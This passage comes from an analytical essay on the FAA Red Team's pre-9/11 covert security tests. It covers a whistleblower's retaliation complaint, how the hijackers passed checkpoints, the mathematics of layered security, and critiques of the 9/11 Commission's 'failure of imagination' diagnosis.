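Kaplan rejected the answer as unreasonable. She pointed out that Mead had criticized the agents' managers and found no wrongdoing by the agents themselves. The TSA had in effect excluded the agents who found the weaknesses. Loy had not identified the managers who failed to get the weaknesses fixed or said what had happened to those managers.

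Some of the responsibility can be traced to Boivin, who wrote the thin charter, and Flynn, who ran CAS from 1993 to 2000, when its headquarters was not tracking corrections. Both had retired, so the department could no longer discipline them as employees. Dzakovic said that many other managers had moved to the TSA and been promoted there, or had stayed at the FAA. Kaplan recommended that whoever oversaw the TSA next should take up the question. No manager is known to have been disciplined over the Red Team.

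### The retaliation complaint

Dzakovic also complained to the Office of Special Counsel that his employers had punished him for speaking out. He had lost his position as a team leader and moved to the TSA. He told the Commission that he spent most of 2002 there punching holes in paper and assembling binders for new staff. In January 2003 he received another post, which Loy said would use his skill at assessing threats but Dzakovic called make-work. He said that Hancasky had received similar treatment merely for being a witness.

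Dzakovic's loss of his Red Team job is weak evidence of retaliation, because the whole team stood down and none of its members went on to the new one. The menial work he was given is better evidence. In AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11*, TSA spokesman Darrin Kayser would not comment on the allegation of retaliation, but said that many employees had worked outside their old duties during the move from the FAA. The article also reports that Dzakovic's pay of about $110,000 a year had not been cut. A clumsy reorganisation could explain a few months of hole-punching, but it less easily explains several years of what he called "entry-level idiot work".

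Dzakovic told Salon that a TSA manager asked him for a report on what he had learned at the FAA, and that ten days after he delivered it the agency moved him to its general aviation division and gave him simple computer jobs. The dates are uncertain, which weakens the apparent link between the report and the transfer. By Salon's account, he had already spent a year in another TSA division before the transfer, but Mead had listed him under general aviation in August 2002, when the TSA was less than a year old.

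In March 2003 Kaplan promised a vigorous investigation of the complaint. She also publicly thanked Dzakovic for his courage and urged the President to use his expertise. There is no known public record of the complaint's outcome.

### What the public could not check

Dzakovic told the Commission that the final report on his disclosure was "illegally being kept secret". This was at least partly wrong, because the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) had announced in March that Mead's report and Kaplan's letter were available on its website. However, the public version of Loy's reply had gaps where the TSA had marked text as sensitive security information, and Mead had left all such material out of his report. Dzakovic argued that the law allowed the government to withhold only classified information from such reports. He thought sensitive security information, a lower category, was kept secret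 in the same way as classified information but without the same safeguards.

The omissions mattered most in disputes about numbers. Outsiders could read that failures rose slightly after agents began giving notice, and that the statistical binder showed no pattern of abandoned tests. They could not see the failure rates before and after the change, the number of missions, how many missions involved notice, or a count of the tests, so they had to trust either Mead or Dzakovic on each finding.

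Some of this was reasonable to withhold, because a current list of detection rates by airport would help an attacker choose an airport. The case for withholding yearly totals that named no airport is much weaker, especially once the TSA had replaced both the screeners and the rules. GAO had published national detection rates in the 1980s.

Sullivan learned that the TSA had redacted some pages of the guide that airline screeners used before the attacks. In a note to the September 11 Digital Archive's *Exhibit 16 Checkpoint Operators Guide*, he suggested that the pages were redacted because the airlines wanted to limit their legal liability. That was his inference, and he offered no document in which an official gave that reason.

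The 9/11 Commission could see restricted material, but it did not publish a separate judgment on Dzakovic's allegations. He told Salon that the Commission had turned down his offer of his 500-page file. In *Former FAA Special Agent Writes To Thomas Kean*, Sullivan (2004) complained to the Commission's chairman about a lack of accountability and about information "inexplicably left out" of its final report. The Commission's staff had also written a detailed study of the four flights and aviation security. According to the National Archives, the government first released it, with redactions, in January 2005, five months after the Commission closed. After a second review that September, the Justice Department released a version with fewer redactions.

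## Whether acting on the findings would have stopped the hijackings

The Commission staff's study, *Staff Report* (2004), is the fullest public account of how the nineteen hijackers got past airport security. It suggests that better detection of guns and bombs, which the Red Team mostly tested, would probably not have stopped them, because they appear to have carried short knives that the rules allowed. The team's findings could still have helped indirectly. In 1996 the FAA had airlines search the hand luggage of passengers who fitted a risk profile. It dropped these searches when it computerised the profile as CAPPS the following year, partly because officials believed that ordinary checkpoint screening worked well enough, though the Red Team's results were strong evidence that it did not.

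### What happened at the checkpoints

Ten of the nineteen hijackers were "selectees", passengers marked for extra security. CAPPS, the computer screening system, apparently picked Mohamed Atta, the leader, at random. An airline agent at the Dulles check-in desk picked two brothers because one had no photo identification and both seemed suspicious. CAPPS presumably chose the other seven by their profiles. It selected at most 7 percent of passengers, and random selection at that rate would have picked one or two of the nineteen.

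The profile therefore worked better than its critics might expect, but selection affected only checked bags. It had no effect on three of the five selectees on American Airlines Flight 77, who had checked none. The table combines the staff's findings with those in *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report.

| Flight and airport | Selectees | Evidence from the checkpoint | Weapons reported from the aircraft |
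|---|---|---|---|
| American 11, Boston Logan | 4 of 5, including Atta at Portland | No video at Logan | Knives, Mace or a similar spray, bomb threat |
| United 175, Boston Logan | None of 5 | No video | Knives, Mace, bomb threat |
| American 77, Washington Dulles | 5 of 5 | Video of all five men | Knives, box cutters |
| United 93, Newark | 1 of 4 | No video | Knives, bomb threat |

At Dulles, three of the men set off the first metal detector. Khalid al Mihdhar then passed through a second detector without an alarm. Majed Moqed and Nawaf al Hazmi set off the second one too, so a screener checked each of them with a hand-held wand and let him through. Hazmi had an object clipped to his back pocket that nobody has identified. Screeners also swiped his shoulder bag for traces of explosives, a test that would not have revealed a knife.

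An expert who reviewed the video for the Commission called the screening "marginal at best". He found the wanding sloppy and incomplete, and said the screeners never established why the two men had set off the alarms. He also saw none of the random secondary checks of hand luggage that the FAA required.

The screening of Hazmi was the clearest documented lapse of the morning, but even a careful screener might have let him through. He had bought Leatherman multi-tools, which include a folding knife, about two weeks earlier. If one of these was on his pocket, the screener should have found it, looked at it and given it back.

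Atta and Abdul Aziz al Omari went through two checkpoints because they began the day with a short flight from Portland, Maine. The Portland video suggests that neither man set off the metal detector, and no screener opened their bags. For Logan and Newark, the 9/11 Commission's staff had only the memories of screeners and supervisors, who recalled nothing unusual. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, the staff's January 2004 statement, found no reason to think that screening was fundamentally different there, which is plausible but impossible to check.

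### Short knives, box cutters and Mace

Several hijackers bought knives in the weeks before the attacks. Atta bought two Swiss Army knives at Zurich airport in July and a Leatherman in Florida in August. Three of the Flight 175 hijackers bought two short-bladed knives, a set of snap knives and another Leatherman on the same day. Callers from all four aircraft reported knives. Only one caller, on Flight 77, mentioned box cutters, though investigators found a similar tool where Flight 93 crashed.

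The FAA's rules barred knives with blades of 4 inches or more. The airlines' checkpoint guide, which they wrote in cooperation with the FAA, explicitly allowed shorter ones unless a reasonable person would find them menacing or local law banned them. When the staff asked a manager who had overseen checkpoints for an airline whether screeners used this discretion, the manager replied, "It didn't work that way."

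According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, the FAA allowed short knives because it did not consider them menacing, most local laws permitted them, and metal detectors would have had to be much more sensitive to find them. The detectors were set to react to at least as much metal as a .22-calibre handgun contains. In 1993 officials rejected a complete ban on knives because the extra false alarms would have caused congestion.

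A rough calculation suggests that lines were a bigger obstacle than labour costs. US airports handled about 1.8 million passengers a day. If more sensitive detectors had set off alarms for an additional one in five passengers, and each check had taken a minute, screeners would have spent an extra 6,000 hours a day, or 750 eight-hour shifts, in a workforce of about 18,000. But many of those checks would have fallen in the morning rush, when a few minutes' delay could make people miss their flights.

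The FAA knew a short knife could be dangerous. Its 1994 assessment of threats to aviation listed such knives among the weaknesses a hijacker could use, and an airline training video from 1984 showed a hijacker holding one to a crew member's throat. But short knives were not an approved test item, so the FAA's tests did not measure whether screeners found them. The Red Team's tests in 2000 and 2001 concentrated on explosives. In 2000, the main checkpoint for Flight 11 at Logan reported confiscating 13 guns, 8 grenades and no knives. Somebody very likely brought a long knife to such a busy checkpoint that year, so screeners were probably missing them, letting them through or not recording them.

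The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security-Related Findings and Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* lists both lax screening and permissive knife rules among the weaknesses the hijackers exploited. The evidence about the rules is stronger. Even perfect screening would have let most of the known knives through, because the rules allowed them. Poor screening probably let the spray through, but there is no proof that it let through any other banned item.

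The checkpoint guide classed box cutters as restricted items, which passengers could not take into the cabin, but did not explain how to tell them from permitted pocket utility knives. A supervisor at Logan recalled that box cutters could go through once somebody had removed the blade. Strict enforcement might have kept some of the Flight 77 team's weapons out of the cabin. However, a passenger caught with a box cutter could put it in his checked luggage and continue to the gate, perhaps still carrying a permitted knife.

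Passengers could not bring Mace or pepper spray into the cabin without the airline's express permission. Callers on Flights 11 and 175 reported a spray, and investigators found pepper spray in a checked bag of Atta's that never made it onto his flight. The hijackers seem to have used the spray to drive people away from the cockpit, and better searches might have found it.

### Searching the selectees

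The 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights*, a second staff statement from January 2004, argued that closer screening of selectees would have "stood a better chance" of finding the spray. The later staff study raised the possibility that such a search would also have turned up parts of a fake bomb or unnerved one of the hijackers.

The FAA had several reasons for giving up the searches. They caused delays and annoyed passengers, and one senior FAA official said emptying people's bags at the gate had drawn objections from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Justice Department, which feared discrimination. A designer of CAPPS said policymakers also worried that screeners would concentrate on selectees and neglect everyone else. These were reasonable concerns. But another important reason was the belief that checkpoints worked, and the Red Team was collecting evidence against it in 1997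 and 1998, just as CAPPS came into use. The former head of the airlines' trade association later questioned the decision because checkpoint screening was so poor.

Restoring the searches would have been a sensible response to the Red Team's results, and it would not have required new scanners or better-paid screeners. It would have stopped a hijacking on September 11 only if CAPPS had selected the man carrying the banned item, the search had found it, and the hijackers could not have gone ahead without it.

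Suppose one of the five hijackers on Flight 11 carried the spray, each was equally likely to have it, and a search would have found it half the time. CAPPS selected three of the five in Boston, so the chance of finding the spray there would have been 3/5 × 1/2, or 30 percent. If losing the spray would have stopped the hijacking one time in three, the searches would have had a 10 percent chance of saving the aircraft. The one-in-three figure is a guess, but it should not be very high, because the hijackers of Flight 77 took over their aircraft without any reported spray or bomb threat.

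Searching selectees would have had no chance of finding a weapon on Flight 175's hijackers, because none of them was a selectee. The chance would have been highest on Flight 77, where all five hijackers were selectees and would have had to open their bags. If two of them carried box cutters, and a search would have found each one half the time, screeners would have had a 75 percent chance of finding at least one. Under the existing rules, finding one would have led only to a discussion about putting it in checked luggage. To stop the hijackers, screeners would have needed to call the police when they found a box cutter on a selectee, which no rule told them to do.

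These estimates assume that the hijackers would have stuck to the same plan. The 9/11 Commission staff believed that the hijackers had developed a plan they expected to work at any checkpoint, had practised it on test flights, and "did not count on a sloppy screener". If the FAA had been searching selectees since 1997, the hijackers might have noticed and left the spray at home. They might also have decided that the risk was too great and delayed the attack, which would have given investigators more time to find them.

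The State Department's TIPOFF watchlist of more than 60,000 known and suspected terrorists could also have helped keep two of the hijackers off Flight 77. It included Hazmi and Mihdhar, but the FAA had not received their names, and its own no-fly list had only 12 people on it. Flynn argued in *Statement of Cathal L. Flynn* (2004) that the attacks could have been disrupted, perhaps completely defeated, if airlines had refused to board men whom the intelligence agencies already knew by name. For Flight 77, this is more convincing than any argument about screening, since a ban would have removed two of the five hijackers whatever they were carrying. But the Red Team did not test watchlists, so the argument has little to do with its work.

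### Why there were no guns

Flynn also thought it "a reasonable surmise" that the hijackers had left guns behind because checkpoints might detect them. This may seem hard to square with the Red Team's results, since Dzakovic said that more than two-thirds of the team's guns got through. But an attack that depends on several people getting through is much riskier than a single attempt. If each gun had a two-thirds chance of passing and the hijackers had taken one onto each flight, the chance of getting all four through would have been

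(2/3)^4 ≈ 0.20

If the hijackers had carried guns, they would have lost at least one about 80 percent of the time. Screeners would also have called the police if they found a gun, whereas they would normally have returned a pocketknife. Checkpoints that usually failed the Red Team's tests could therefore have deterred the hijackers from using guns. Mead also told the Commission that the checkpoints had provided "a deterrent value for certain types of threat".

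Flynn's inference is plausible, but the evidence fits another explanation equally well. The hijackers may never have wanted guns, because short knives were legal and they expected crews to cooperate. Investigators found no sign that any of them had bought a firearm. The hijackers were reportedly told to use weapons that checkpoints could not detect, which suggests they took screening seriously and supports Flynn's inference a little.

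### Whether the hijackers chose Logan for its weaknesses

Two of the four flights left from Logan, where Brian Sullivan had warned of weak checkpoints that spring. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the hijackers had targeted any particular airport or airline, although many people concluded that they had picked Logan because of its weak checkpoints. The hijackers had booked transcontinental flights that carried heavy fuel loads, used the types of large Boeing aircraft they had trained to fly, and were scheduled to leave at almost the same time.

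FAA test results fit this finding. Newark met or exceeded the national average for metal detection, physical searches and X-rays, yet the hijackers used it. Dulles was above average for physical searches and below average for the other two. Logan's scores were mixed and did not make it stand out. But these were the FAA's ordinary tests, so they show only that the three airports did about equally well on fairly easy tasks. The hijackers also could not have seen the scores. They could have seen the local television report on Logan, but there is no evidence that they did.

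If the Commission is right, fixing Logan's checkpoints in the summer of 2001 would have done little to prevent the attacks. The hijackers had no known reason to avoid Logan if its screening became stricter, because their knives would still have been legal.

### On board the aircraft

Once the hijackers had boarded, there was almost nothing to stop them. The FAA had 33 air marshals and assigned them to international flights. Even if it had put them on random flights in pairs, with each pair taking one flight a day, they would have covered only 16 of about 25,000 daily flights. The chance of having a pair on at least one of the four hijacked aircraft would have been about one in 390.

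Under a policy called the Common Strategy, crews learned to avoid confrontation, accommodate hijackers' demands where necessary and land as soon as possible. The policy assumed that hijackers wanted to negotiate, usually for asylum or the release of prisoners. It was based on decades of hijackings, in which patience had usually saved lives. It gave no guidance on suicide hijackings, which the FAA considered unlikely.

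FAA rules required crews to keep the cockpit door locked, but a determined person could force it open. The same key opened the cockpit doors of all Boeing 757s and 767s, and every American Airlines flight attendant carried a copy. United kept a copy near the cockpit. On Flight 175, it was in the overhead bin above the first row of seats.

A stronger cockpit door would have made little difference without a policy of refusing hijackers entry. When people proposed reinforced doors in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union's security committee said he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. Such a policy would have made just as little difference with the existing doors, so the airlines needed both, along with better control of the keys.

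A former Red Team member told the Commission that security staff should defend against any hijacking in the same way and worry about the motive later. This is right at the checkpoint, because a hijacker needs a weapon whether he wants to divert the plane or crash it into a building. But it is wrong in the cabin, where cooperating with him will probably save everyone if he wants to divert the plane but not if he wants to crash it.

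Flight 93 shows how much depended on what people on board believed. Passengers learned by telephone that other hijacked aircraft had hit the World Trade Center, and at 9:57 they attacked the hijackers. Six minutes later the aircraft crashed in a field about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. The passengers had no new equipment or training, but they knew that cooperating would not save them. Their resistance protected the target but came too late to save anyone on board.

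None of the Red Team's known tests covered what crews would do in a hijacking. The FAA could have acted on every test result and still left the Common Strategy unchanged.

### Why the layers failed together

Officials called aviation security a "layered" system, in which one measure would catch what another missed. The staff study counted six layers and judged four of them relevant to the attacks: intelligence, passenger prescreening, checkpoint screening and security on board. The calculation for Germany's extra checks applies here too: if each of four independent layers stops a fraction *d* of attackers, the share that gets through is

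(1 − *d*)^4

If each of the four layers stops 10 percent of attempts, about 66 percent (0.9^4) get through, compared with 0.01 percent (0.1^4) if each stops 90 percent. Aviation engineers rely partly on the same multiplication when they add backup systems to an aircraft, aiming to reduce the risk of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion.

The formula stops working when the layers share an assumption. Suppose that a fraction *s* of attacks break an assumption that all four layers depend on, so that none of the layers stops them, and that the layers work independently against the rest. The share that gets through is then

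*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)^4

With *d* at 90 percent and *s* at 10 percent, about 10 percent of attacks succeed, a thousand times as many as when *s* is zero. Raising *d* to 99 percent hardly helps, because nearly all the successful attacks are ones the layers were never designed to stop. The shared assumption matters much less when *d* is only 10 percent. Raising *s* from zero to 10 percent then increases the share of attacks that succeed from 66 to 69 percent.

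Attackers also choose their methods, so anyone who learns the assumption behind the security layers can plan an attack that breaks it, which makes *s* equal to 1 for that attack. The hijackers could learn most of what they needed by reading published reports and taking a few flights.

Several layers relied on the assumption that the attacker wanted to survive. This was why airlines matched bags to passengers, CAPPS concentrated on checked luggage, and crews expected to negotiate. The knife rule did not depend on it directly, but a short knife was far more useful against a crew trained to give way. Defense Daily's *Panel Finds 9/11 Hijackers Exploited Glaring Gaps in Defenses* compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, a standard model in aviation safety in which an accident happens when the holes line up. In this case, the holes lined up partly because the same assumption had caused several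 of them.

Confidence in checkpoint screening also weakened other layers of security. The air marshal programme began to shrink after airports introduced screening, and the FAA stopped requiring searches of selectees' hand luggage partly because it trusted the checkpoints. Some officials took the long absence of domestic hijackings as proof that screening worked. If the checkpoints were as poor as the Red Team reported, they could not replace the measures the FAA had cut back.

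Acting on the Red Team's findings would have raised the chance of stopping at least one of the four hijacking teams, but the evidence does not support Dzakovic's claim that the attacks "could and should have been completely avoided". The 9/11 Commission gave him some support when it called every security layer relevant to hijackings "seriously flawed". But the Red Team mostly measured how well screeners did their job, while the hijackers benefited more from what the rules allowed and what crews were trained to do. The findings would have helped mainly if they had led the FAA to resume searching selectees.

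Testing each layer separately can estimate *d* but will usually miss *s*. To find the shared weakness, Red Team agents would have had to follow a single plan from the ticket counter to the cockpit door, carrying a Leatherman and a can of pepper spray and asking at each stage what would happen next. Under the FAA's rules, a screener who found the Leatherman and handed it back would have passed the test.

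## The "failure of imagination" diagnosis and its critics

There is no record that anyone at the FAA tested aviation security, from the ticket counter to the cockpit, against hijackers who were ready to die. The 9/11 Commission treated such gaps as failures of imagination. Its critics thought the bigger problem was that officials failed to act, which seems closer to what happened to the Red Team's findings.

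### Four kinds of failure

The 9/11 Commission concluded in *Foresight—and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of its final report, that the attacks revealed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. By a failure of imagination it partly meant that leaders knew Osama bin Laden was dangerous but did not grasp how many people his organisation, al Qaeda, might kill, or how soon. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, was among the most alarmed. Yet when he wrote to the national security adviser a week before the attacks, he asked her to imagine the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans, rather than thousands.

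The policy failure was that neither President Clinton nor President Bush took major action against al Qaeda's base in Afghanistan. The capabilities failure was that agencies still relied on late Cold War tools. The most serious weaknesses were at home, and the Commission called the FAA's ability to take "aggressive, anticipatory security measures" especially weak. To describe the management failure, it compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. The FAA had the same problem on a smaller scale, since airlines made their promises to headquarters while field offices did the inspections.

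These categories overlap. The Commission thought stronger action in Afghanistan had seemed disproportionate because leaders underestimated the threat, so it attributed part of the policy failure to a failure of imagination.

The chapter opens by quoting a warning about hindsight from Roberta Wohlstetter. In her study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, she observed that it is far easier to tell which signals mattered after an attack than before it. The FAA's intelligence unit had to make that judgment beforehand, and according to the Commission staff's *Staff Report*, it received nearly 200 pieces of threat information a day, or about 73,000 a year. If ten of the year's items concerned a real plot, and analysts flagged nine of them along with 1 percent of the rest, they would have flagged about 740 items, nearly 99 percent of them false alarms.

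The difficulty of predicting attacks excuses much of what analysts missed, but it is a much weaker excuse for ignoring test results. When screeners at Frankfurt missed 31 simulated bombs in 31 tests, anyone could see that the screening did not work without predicting an attack. Hindsight distorts only the judgment of how much that failure mattered, because nobody in 1996 could know whether terrorists would next attack through the baggage hold, the checkpoint or some other route.

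### What officials had already imagined

The idea of using an aircraft as a weapon predated 2001, and the 9/11 Commission listed several examples. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner, probably to destroy it over Paris but possibly to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. Early the next year an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef told the Philippine authorities that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August and September 1998, US intelligence received reports of a Libyan plan to crash a plane into the World Trade Center and of a plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. Nobody could corroborate either report.

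Some officials also considered how they would respond to such an attack. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington, and he asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they would do. The Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but they would need the President to approve rules of engagement and had no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear answer. Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards US airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea as unrealistic and too much of a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea.

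The FAA's analysts had also considered suicide hijacking. In August 1999 the intelligence office of CAS, the Red Team's own division, summarised the hijacking threat from bin Laden and included a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main scenarios. The analysts judged it unlikely and called it "an option of last resort", because they assumed that bin Laden would hijack an aircraft to bargain for the release of prisoners, which hijackers can do only while they and their hostages are alive. They expected him to seek above all the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, an Egyptian cleric held in the United States over a plot to bomb New York landmarks.

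The conclusion follows if al Qaeda's aim was an exchange of prisoners, and the analysts had some reason to think it was. The President's intelligence briefing of 4 December 1998 had described a plan to hijack aircraft and free Rahman. But al Qaeda had already used suicide truck bombs, which also gave it no chance to bargain. The analysts needed a better account of what bin Laden wanted. The CIA was better placed to provide one, but it wrote no assessment of possible hijackings.

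By the spring of 2001 the FAA's analysts had partly corrected this. The *Staff Report* quotes their briefings for airport security officials, which said that if hijackers wanted to "commit suicide in a spectacular explosion", a domestic hijacking "would probably be preferable". A year earlier the FAA had told airlines that a terrorist hijacking was more likely abroad, partly because hijackers would want a friendly place to land and would have to refuel to reach one from the United States, but suicide hijackers would not need to do either. However, the analysts added on a CD-ROM sent to airlines and airports that spring that, fortunately, there was no sign of any group "currently thinking in that direction".

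The Commission therefore conceded that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". The FAA's analysts had imagined one, but this had little effect on the agency's rules. Its planning documents did not list suicide hijacking as a threat, and its policymakers wanted "specific and credible" evidence before urgently tightening security, which the FAA's own intelligence officials said was rare. In early July 2001 White House officials warned the agency's head of security, Michael Canavan, and others about the growing threat. The FAA's next security directives, on 27 July, dealt with charter flights to and from Cuba, police officers' identification and one new name for the no-fly list.

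The 9/11 Commission also found that neither Garvey nor her deputy routinely read the daily intelligence, and that the intelligence unit had little part in making policy. So some people at the FAA had considered suicide hijacking, but the idea had not reached most of the people who could have changed the rules. The Red Team's results had similarly stayed largely within the same division. Nothing in the Commission's account suggests that anyone connected the two and asked what a suicide hijacker could get through a checkpoint.

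### The four-step method

The Commission did not want agencies to wait for inspired individuals. It thought they could make imagination a routine, and it described a method for anticipating surprise attacks that US intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify signs that would reveal preparations for the most dangerous kinds.
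3. Collect intelligence on those signs where possible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous attacks, or at least arrange for earlier warning.

The 9/11 Commission found that the Counterterrorist Center, the CIA's unit for tracking terrorist groups, had done no red-team analysis of how a terrorist might use a plane as a weapon, although suicide attacks had become a principal tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists. The Commission believed such analysis would soon have shown that the hard part was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been a natural sign to look for. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported his concern about Middle Eastern men at flight schools. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The head of the CIA received a briefing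 on him entitled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but nobody connected it to a possible attack.

The Commission may have relied on hindsight here, since it knew which constraint had mattered. An analyst in 1999 could have listed dozens of possible attacks, each with its own signs. But the *Staff Report* provides evidence that an analyst could have recognized flight training as a sign. In 1998, three years before the attacks, the FBI had asked its field offices to check whether Islamist extremists in their areas were taking flying lessons.

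The same episode weakens the case for blaming a failure of imagination. Neither the FAA's representative at the FBI nor the FBI's manager for civil aviation knew about the 1998 request or the Phoenix report. A good red-team analysis from the CIA might also have failed to reach the officials who needed it. The Counterterrorist Center also lacked enough people to write one. It had 30 to 40 analysts, who mostly worked on collecting intelligence, and the head of its new strategic assessment branch started work on 10 September 2001.

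The fourth step, adopting defences, was partly the FAA's job. The Commission said that neither aviation security experts nor the intelligence agencies had analysed the defences on board aircraft as a system, and that the FAA had only reacted to specific threats. The Red Team had been measuring some of the defences on the ground for a decade, so it is surprising that the Commission wrote so little about it.

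### The Red Team in the Commission's reports

In its discussion of imagination, the Commission uses the term "red team" only for analysis on paper. Its chapter on the FAA says that many government reports had shown checkpoints performing poorly, but it does not mention the FAA's Red Team, which had tested them most realistically. The final report mentions the Red Team in its endnotes, in connection with Logan airport.

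The *Staff Report* briefly describes the team as an "elite unit" sent to find vulnerabilities and cites its results from 1997 and 1998. In the public version, the government blacked out the detection rates and nearly all of the accompanying list of "significant screening problems". The only legible entry on the list is a lack of supervision at checkpoints.

The team had mostly tested for guns and bombs, which gave the Commission a sensible reason not to dwell on it. The figures were also secret, so they would have been awkward to discuss in a public report. But a reader of the two chapters learns that the government failed to think like an attacker without learning that the FAA had employed people to do so and then lost track of what came of their findings.

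### The case that officials knew enough

Johnson and Madin wrote in *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy* that what stood out about US counterterrorism before 2001 was that its flaws "were long appreciated and nothing was done to correct them". That description fits much of the FAA's record well, but "nothing" is too strong, because the agency wrote to the airlines, trained screeners at Frankfurt and proposed a rule to certify screening companies.

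The best example is the searching of selectees. According to the *Staff Report*, the FAA's contingency plan, at the alert level in force on 11 September, required screeners to search selectees' hand luggage or check it with an approved device, and to pat the selectees down or use a wand. But the FAA's order introducing CAPPS did not require any of this, and the videos from Portland and Dulles show no sign of it. The FAA had already written down the measure that might have helped most but left it out of the instructions that airlines followed, an omission it could have found by comparing the two documents.

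Another example is the dispute over what airlines had to do at checkpoints. Federal rules required them to "prevent or deter" the carrying of weapons onto aircraft. The FAA tried to change this to "prevent and detect", which would have tied the airlines' duty more closely to what testers measured, but the airlines successfully resisted. Under the old wording, an airline could cite the absence of hijackings as evidence that it was deterring them, however many weapons the Red Team got through. Everyone involved understood the difference between the two standards, so the disagreement was over policy.

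The handling of the watchlist was a failure of management. Flynn told the 9/11 Commission that he first heard of the State Department's TIPOFF list at the Commission's hearings in January 2004. Vice President Gore's commission had recommended in 1997 that the FBI and CIA find a way to use intelligence on suspected terrorists in screening passengers. It did not mention suicide hijackings, but its recommendation would have been useful against them.

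Many of these steps fit what a witness from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told Congress in testimony published as Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*. The witness agreed that more imagination would help but warned that officials needed more than a reminder to be creative. Good intelligence work also takes judgment, common sense, "walking the beat" and a sensible allocation of resources. Congress cannot order anyone to have the right idea, but it can order an agency to hold an exercise, write a report or check that an airline has retrained its screeners.

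### Whether the reforms follow from the diagnosis

Congress responded to the Commission with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which reorganised the intelligence agencies. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, attacked both the law and the Commission's analysis in a book the next year. According to its publisher, the Hoover Institution (2005), he found the analysis superficial, thought the Commission had exaggerated the benefits of centralising control over intelligence, and faulted it for neglecting existing scholarship on surprise attacks and organisations. *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (Long and Rovner, 2005) also criticised the Commission's analysis.

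Posner's pessimism extended beyond the law. In *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, Anderson (2005) took the book's main message to be that there are strong limits on preventing serious surprise attacks, and that the United States had probably already reached them. If this is right, it strengthens the case for acting on covert tests, because an airline can fix a checkpoint without predicting who will attack it or when.

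Falkenrath (2004) made a narrower criticism of *The 9/11 Commission Report*. A former deputy homeland security adviser to President Bush, he highly praised the report's historical chapters. But he argued that its recommendations were not based on its analysis of the events, and that its discussion of the four failures did not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks or identify which officials were responsible.

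His first point is only partly right about aviation. The Commission listed changes the FAA might have considered if it had seriously examined suicide hijacking, but it did not estimate how much each would have helped. Its management findings also support better intelligence sharing, though not necessarily more central control. His point about responsibility is stronger. A "failure of imagination" can describe a whole government without naming anyone, and no published finding identifies which FAA manager should have tracked the airlines' corrections.

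The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* argues that the Commission's leaders put good relations with the victims' families and bipartisan unity ahead of accuracy, and that public anger carried an "ill-conceived" reorganisation into law. An impersonal diagnosis would have made unanimity easier, but that does not make it wrong. The outcome alone is not enough to support the article's harsh view of the leaders' motives.

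Even if the critics are right about the law, the diagnosis could still be sound. A new head of intelligence could not have made people imaginative by ordering them to be, but this is a reason to doubt the remedy and offers little evidence about the cause.

Two years before the Commission reported, Parker and Stern's *Blindsided?* (2002) rejected the common view of the attacks as a "bolt from the blue". It explored three kinds of explanation from research on strategic surprise: psychological, organisational and political, the last concerning what reaches the agenda. The study was preliminary, but its categories fit the FAA. The psychological explanation, the only one of the three that is mainly about imagination, is that analysts expected hijackers to bargain. The organisational explanation is that findings were lost between headquarters and the field. The political explanation is that the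 agenda was full of flight delays, which Garvey and Congress both treated as urgent in 2001.

### What imagination would have added

The best defence of the Commission's diagnosis is that testing known methods of attack does not reveal new ones. The Red Team showed little sign of looking beyond expected threats, although its charter did not limit the kinds of test it could run. Managers may have influenced what it tested, as Dzakovic alleged. But having a team of mock attackers did not guarantee that anyone would think of the 9/11 attack.

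The defence is stronger for some security measures than for others, because they did not all depend equally on a new idea of what hijackers might do. The 9/11 Commission named six changes that the FAA might have considered. Three of them make sense against any hijacker: longer no-fly lists, searches of selectees and air marshals on domestic flights. Hijacking was already a familiar threat. The *Staff Report* gives 64 cases worldwide between 1996 and 2000, compared with three of sabotage. The other three changes were a different kind of training for crews, stronger cockpit doors, and better preparation of air traffic controllers and NORAD, and these depended much more on expecting hijackers who would not negotiate. Imagination could also have helped with the first three, by making them seem worth the cost.

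Crew training shows how much it matters which kind of attack officials expect. Suppose a hijacked aircraft carries 100 people. If the hijackers are suicidal and the crew cooperates, everyone aboard dies, along with *G* people on the ground, while resistance prevents the crash half the time. If the hijackers want to bargain, cooperation saves everyone and resistance costs ten lives on average. Let *r* be the probability that the hijackers are suicidal. Resistance then saves more lives than it costs if

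0.5 × *r* × (100 + *G*) > 10 × (1 − *r*)

*r* must be above about 17 percent if nobody on the ground is at risk, but only above about 1.8 percent if a crash would kill 1,000 people on the ground. These numbers are invented, but they show how the FAA's analysts could be right that suicide hijackings were unlikely and the agency could still be wrong to leave its training unchanged. Seeing this in advance required imagining both the hijackers' intention and a crash into a full building.

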